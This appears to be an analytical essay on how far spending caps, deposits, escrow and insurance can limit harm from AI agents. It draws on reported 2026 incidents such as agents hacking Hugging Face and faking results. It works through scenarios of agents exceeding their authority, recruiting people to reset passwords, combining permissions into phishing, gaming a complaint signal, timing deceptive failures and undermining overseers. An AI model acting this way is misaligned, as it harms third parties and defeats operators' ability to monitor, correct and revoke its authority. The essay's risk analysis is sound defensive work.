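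| $250,000 transfer | Error | Spending cap on each transfer |
| 24,000-franc commitment | Agent exceeded its instructions | Cap that counts promises as well as payments |
| Cancelled gym booking | Agent exceeded its instructions, and the booking system lacked a check | Block on irreversible actions that affect other people |

The last column doesn't list a stake because a stake wouldn't have limited the harm in any of these cases, though it could have paid for some of it afterwards. A cap works well only for the two incidents with a clear money value. Neither a spending cap nor a payout would have restored what the customers lost when datasets were copied at Hugging Face.

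### Who paid

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing power so that the platform's users could build cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes this as a request, not a lawsuit. OpenAI later discussed investing $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA hackearan Hugging Face* (2026). None of these accounts mentions compensation for Hugging Face's losses. With a stake held in escrow, Hugging Face would not have had to ask, but someone would have had to set the amount before anyone had seen such an attack.

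Infobae reports that a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, claiming that the incident had forced it to divert staff. Lawyers described the case as the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for systems that acted on their own. OpenAI called the claim baseless but accepted that the incident was serious. California also sued on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general said the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem.

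SGGP, citing NBC News, reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* that METR has separately documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. An insurer couldn't calculate a failure rate from either count without knowing how many runs the companies carried out. If developers disclose only a third of their incidents, a premium based on public cases would be far too low. Rosanes points out in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that standard cyber insurance was not designed for a loss like the one at Hugging Face.

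Individual users usually pay for their agents' mistakes. Under current American law an agent can't be held responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), and Finder reports that users are responsible. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains that a bank treats a wrong purchase as authorised if the customer gave the agent permission to buy, and says American Express is the only card provider that covers such errors. It advises giving an agent a separate account with a small balance, which caps the agent's spending as long as it can't reach the main account.

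Some customers give AI agents their full login details. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* relays reports that large American banks have found agents in customers' accounts doing more than the customers had asked. The reports did not establish any financial losses, but sharing a login gives the agent access to the customer's whole balance.

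## Where credit-risk controls stop bounding the harm an agent can do

An operator who gives an agent its own account with $500 in it can lose at most $500 from that account. But the agent may do far more than $500 of damage with the money, and it can do other damage without spending anything.

A bank that lends $1 million can usually lose no more than that sum and the interest on it, whatever the borrower does with the money. If the borrower buys a truck and causes a crash, the victims normally have a claim against the borrower, not the bank. But an operator answers for what its agent does, so its exposure includes the harm the agent causes as well as the money the agent controls.

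A credit control limits the harm itself only if seven conditions hold:

1. People can measure the harm in money.
2. The harm falls on someone the control protects.
3. The agent can do harm only through the authority that the operator counted.
4. Someone holds enough assets to pay for the harm, and the victims can seize them.
5. The control takes effect before the harm is complete.
6. Separate limits cover separate risks, so the agent can't do extra harm by combining what they allow.
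7. The agent can't manipulate the signal that triggers the control.

Suppose all seven conditions hold, the operator has counted $50,000 of authority, and someone has posted a $20,000 deposit. The agent can do at most $50,000 of harm, the deposit pays for $20,000, and the victims lose at most $30,000. If a condition fails, they may lose much more. The list of conditions and any examples below without a named source are inferences from how lenders' controls work.

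### Preventing harm and paying for it

Caps, blocked actions, staged permissions and revocable credentials limit what an agent can do. Collateral and insurance pay for losses after they occur. Escrow does both, because it withholds the money at first and refunds the customer if the work is bad. Hua and colleagues similarly distinguish safeguards in the model, which make failure less likely, from settlement rules, which determine who bears the loss.

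Preventive controls can work without meeting all seven conditions. If an operator blocks an agent from deleting backups, the block works even if nobody can price the backups or afford to replace them, but the operator must have found every way the agent could delete them. Requiring a $1 million deposit instead would leave the deletion possible, and the deposit would help the victim only if someone could price the loss and prove a claim.

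An agent might also accept losing its deposit if it expects to gain more from misconduct. Nagaraj and Lee therefore treat a ban on a catastrophic action as different in kind from a very large penalty. In their model of an arms race between attackers and defenders, removing a dangerous ability protects against attackers of any skill, whereas detection has to keep improving as attackers do. However, the operator can only remove abilities it knows about, and the model allows for new dangerous ones to emerge as capability grows.

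Human review can sometimes replace a ban if it is good enough. In Nagaraj and Lee's example of irreversible transfers, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is about $148,000. Reviewers would have to stop more than 98% of the transfers to reduce that average to the operator's limit of $2,500.

### A secret that nobody can recall

Suppose an agent posts a drug company's secret formula on a public website. The company can collect a $1 million deposit, but the formula stays public. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a bank's capital works because later money can replace money lost earlier. Money can't reverse a leak, and the company may not know for years how much it lost, so nobody could have set the right deposit in advance.

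Courts and insurers already put a price on harm that money can't undo, including injury and death, and a payment might keep the drug company in business. That is a good reason to require a deposit, but a deposit doesn't limit the harm. To limit it, the operator has to keep the formula away from the agent or stop the agent from sending files outside the company. The first option is safer, but it prevents the agent from helping to improve the formula.

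### Strangers to the contract

Suppose a retailer hires another company's agent to promote a product, and the agent floods a small online forum with fake posts until the forum closes. The retailer can claim on the agent's deposit if the campaign fails, but the forum's owner, who has no contract with either company, has no right to it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, notes that such a stranger's only remedy, if any, is under the common law. It adds that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has left open how contracts that allocate risk among several AI agents affect claims in negligence or against an agent's principal.

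Lawmakers could require operators to carry insurance that pays third parties, as many countries do for drivers. They could also make operators liable beyond the deposit. *The Agent Economy* (2026) compares full liability for an agent's human sponsor, compulsory insurance, and a stake posted by the agent. It recommends starting with sponsor liability and moving gradually towards the other two. It objects that sponsors who are liable will control their agents tightly to avoid paying, but tight control is an advantage when the aim is to limit harm.

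*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes limited-liability companies, called A-corps, for AI agents. It argues that existing law would still hold the owners liable in many cases where a person could have prevented the harm. It also says that holding the owner liable deters nothing if prevention was impracticable. That goes a little too far, because an owner who expects to pay may decide not to run the agent at all. The payment would also help the victim.

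### What $50 of computing time can do

Suppose an agent with a $50 spending cap rents a server for a few days and uses it to break into a hospital's records system. The repairs cost $5 million, but a lender would have recorded an exposure of only $50. The agent stayed within its cap, but the cap didn't limit the harm, because the price of computing time is a poor measure of what a skilled user can do with it.

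An operator can respond by limiting kinds of action as well as amounts. It could stop the agent from renting computers, opening accounts or hiring people, and allow purchases only from a list of approved suppliers. This works well for an agent that orders office paper but is much harder for one with an open-ended task. Kolt discusses the instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, which leaves the agent to decide what to sell, to whom and how.

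Agents can also act through people. Kolt cites a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. He also cites a warning that an agent allowed to send email could use it to persuade someone to take an action the agent is not allowed to take. An operator that counts only the agent's own permissions will miss what these people can do.

An agent may gain influence through lawful purchases at fair prices. Suppose it pays ten freelancers a total of $1,000 a month for ordinary work. After a year they trust its messages, and some depend on its orders. One of them also works for the company that manages the operator's computers, and resets a password when the agent asks for a favour. The operator received good value for its $12,000, so its accounts show no loss, and no cap or covenant based on spending would have caught the problem.

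Having people choose the freelancers and handle all contact with them would remove this opportunity, but also much of the reason for using an agent. Influence has no natural unit like dollars or records, so the operator can't simply lower a limit on it. This makes the third condition the hardest to meet for a capable agent with a broad task.

### When the loss exceeds every asset

Suppose an agent causes $100 billion of harm. Its operator and developer together own $30 billion, and their insurers pay another $20 billion, which leaves the victims $50 billion short. Requiring a $10 billion deposit would not reduce that shortfall, because the deposit would come out of the same $30 billion. Since no one can lose more than they own, as Shavell pointed out, a deposit does not limit a loss that exceeds the assets available to pay for it.

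*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether leading AI companies could pay damages of about $20 billion, and suggests that insurers could cover most or all of that amount. Requiring insurance can therefore make it possible to pay the damages from very large accidents. But a developer's own assets may shrink when victims need them, because its share price would probably collapse if investors blamed its model for a disaster, much as EDS's shares fell while its debt to its banks was growing.

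For losses larger than insurers can pay, the remaining option is a public backstop, which Xu and colleagues list alongside mutual pools and indemnities. If the government paid the missing $50 billion, taxpayers would bear that loss instead of the victims. The total harm would be the same, and developers would have less reason to prevent it unless the government also charged or regulated them.

In a financial panic, a public backstop can prevent losses instead of only paying for them, because some of the harm comes from people's fear of what others will do. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) proposes central-bank facilities that provide money automatically. If a central bank is known to step in once prices have fallen by 10%, AI trading systems gain nothing from selling together in a way that pays only after a 20% fall. There is no equivalent for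 a leaked secret or a damaged power station.

### Harm that finishes before the control starts

An operator needs time to notice misuse and cancel a credential, but an agent can publish a company's private security key in a single message. The best safeguard is to require a person's approval before such a message leaves the company. Approval slows the agent down, however, and Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that firms will keep people involved when competitors gain by removing them, or that people can supervise systems running at machine speed.

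Their model suggests that speed can make a crisis more likely as well as harder to stop. Each trader decides whether to stay in a market or flee, and a crisis occurs if enough of them flee. AI traders always get out in time, while a human succeeds with probability p. If μ is the share of AI traders, c the cost of staying and b the payoff from staying when there is no crisis, a crisis occurs whenever the share of traders whose flight would cause one is below

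θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. Without AI traders, θ* is 30%. If half the traders are AI systems, θ* rises to 40%, so a market that would collapse if 35% of traders fled is no longer safe. This result depends on AI systems being better than people at leaving the market in time, and the model leaves out central-bank rescues and trading halts.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring can't change the eventual probability of an irreversible disaster if it has no effect on how often such disasters begin. That assumption may not hold, because an agent that fears discovery might behave better when someone is watching, or wait until nobody is. The proof is therefore a good argument for acting before an irreversible step, but not for giving up monitoring.

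### Limits that an agent can combine

A bank can add up its exposures to find the most it could lose, but an agent's permissions don't add up so neatly.

Suppose an agent may read 1,000 customer records, send 20 emails a day and spend $50. It uses the records to find customers who are waiting for refunds, spends $50 on a website that looks like the company's, and emails 20 of them a link to it. Some enter their bank passwords. The agent has stayed within all three limits, but it has done far more harm than it could have with any one of these permissions alone.

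Extra protection against one risk can't make up for too little protection against another. A company with more reviewers than it needs can't use their spare hours to restore a deleted database. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of an attacker with a fixed amount of effort, better detection pushes the attacker towards irreversible actions that detection can't stop. An operator that tightens a spending limit and sees fewer bad payments may have moved the problem to actions the limit doesn't cover.

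The best reply is to ban dangerous combinations of permissions. The operator could let one agent read customer records and another email outsiders, but never give both permissions to the same agent. The two agents might still cooperate, though. Nagaraj and Lee warn that a compromised agent can persuade another in ordinary language, so separate credentials don't fully isolate the agents. The operator also has to control what they can send each other.

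All these limits may depend on the same people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that checks on an authority can work independently while the authority is only somewhat more capable than its overseers. If it is vastly more capable, the checks weaken together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to understand what the authority is doing. Rost writes about a hypothetical superintelligence in government, so the argument applies only weakly to current agents.

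### Signals that the agent can influence

Suppose an operator halves an agent's spending limit if customers make more than 20 complaints a week. The agent starts giving quick refunds, all lawful and within its authority, to the customers most likely to complain. Weekly complaints fall from 25 to 5, but the agent still overcharges everyone else.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) apply the law to financial supervision in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*. Their later paper suggests that AI traders could anticipate trading halts and find ways round them across several markets.

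The operator could use several signals and change them without notice, but a control that needs no signal is safer. A credential that expires every evening and a fixed cap both limit the agent whether or not anyone has found evidence of misconduct. However, someone must decide whether to renew the credential or raise the cap, and the agent may influence that person. Rost notes that delegation depends on the principal's ability to monitor the agent, judge its work and take the authority back. An agent that understands its operator much better than the operator understands it can undermine all three.

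### AI that people trust most where data are scarcest

Danielsson and Uthemann use the term "wrong-way risk" for the problem of an AI system being least reliable when the most depends on it. This requires no bad intentions. A bank comes to trust an AI system on simple, repetitive tasks with plenty of data, so it gives the system more important decisions. The most important decisions come in financial crises, which are rare and differ in their details. A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43, so even four decades of national data may contain only one. The AI may still give confident advice.

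An AI system's good record can hide a large expected loss. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions. In 999 of them, it is right 99% of the time and a mistake costs $10,000. The last comes in a crisis, when it has a 50% chance of being right and a mistake costs $100 million. Its overall accuracy is 98.95%, almost the same as 99%, but the expected loss is about $100,000 from all the ordinary decisions combined and $50 million from the crisis decision.

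The AI can also increase exposure by setting margins too low, which lets traders take larger, riskier positions with the same collateral. Danielsson and Uthemann offer this as a possibility. Their formal model covers speed and information but not the growth of trust, so the claim about trust is an argument that still needs testing.

In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, the AI fails because it lacks relevant data, whereas a deceptive agent that times its failure may have all the data it needs. In both cases a good record leads the operator to grant more authority before the failure, but the remedies differ. A realistic simulated crisis could expose a system that lacks data, and the operator could then train it further or ask it to report how uncertain it is. Danielsson and Uthemann also recommend comparing systems from several vendors, trained on different data. A deceptive agent could pass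 the simulation and misreport its uncertainty. A cap on authority helps in both cases because it doesn't depend on why the agent fails.

### Whether safeguards lead people to delegate more

Hua and colleagues argue that sensible users will restrict agents to low-stakes tasks if they can't bound the possible loss. The Agentic Risk Standard is meant to overcome that reluctance so that users delegate more, which brings benefits if the cover is good. But users' caution also limited harm that the policy may not cover.

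Suppose an operator without insurance would trust an agent with $50,000. The operator then buys a policy that pays 60% of any loss and raises the agent's limit to $200,000. Its largest possible loss rises from $50,000 to $80,000. Under this policy, the operator's largest possible loss grows whenever it raises the limit to more than 2.5 times the original. If the agent also gets access to more customer records, the potential harm to customers can grow without any increase in their protection.

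*Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone may create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. It argues that liability should depend partly on whether the people responsible checked the agent's constraints. The warning is plausible, but the paper gives no data to support it, and there seems to be no study of whether operators give agents more authority after buying insurance.

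The closest evidence comes from banking. In the early twentieth century, several American states insured deposits at only some of their banks. Charles Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski found in *Stealing Deposits* (2019) that insured banks took more risk and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. Insurance had given depositors less reason to avoid risky banks. The inquiry into the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management likewise concluded that collateral had given professional lenders a false sense of security.

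Neither case shows how large the effect would be for AI agents. An operator whose policy pays 60% still has a reason to be careful, unlike a fully insured depositor. Insurers could also set a limit on the agent's authority and have the policy lapse if the operator raises it without asking. That would protect the insurer and the operator, but a stranger harmed after the policy lapsed would have no insurance to claim on. Lawmakers could require the insurer to pay the stranger first and then recover the money from the operator.

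### The case for covering ordinary losses

There is still a good case for the financial approach despite all these failures. Most agent failures may be ordinary mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account or a badly executed trade, as several of the 2026 incidents were. The loss from such a mistake usually has a clear price and falls on a known customer. A modest deposit can cover it, and the customer doesn't need to know why the agent failed.

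Hua and colleagues compare their standard with bonds for building contractors, malpractice insurance for doctors and escrow for online sellers. None of these eliminates failure, but they let people do business with someone who might fail. The comparison is fair as long as it includes those industries' other safeguards. Doctors also need licences, and inspectors can stop a contractor from using an unsafe building method.

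Financial controls can also encourage prevention. To price a risk, an insurer needs to know what an agent can reach, how long it runs without review and which of its actions are irreversible. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that operators keep a register of agents with much the same information. An operator may discover an unnecessary permission while filling it in. The insurer could then offer a lower premium for removing that permission, which would reduce both the harm and the cost of insuring against it.

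The dispute is about how much weight to give rare disasters. Suppose 1% of jobs fail and the average loss is $200. Ordinary failures cost an average of $2 per job, and a deposit can cover nearly all of them. Deliberate failures that each cause $10 million of harm would cost more than that on average if they happened more than once in five million jobs. No record is long enough to rule that out for high-stakes jobs. An operator can reasonably use deposits and insurance for ordinary failures, but shouldn't treat that cover as a reason to give the agent access to anything it could use to cause the $10 million loss.
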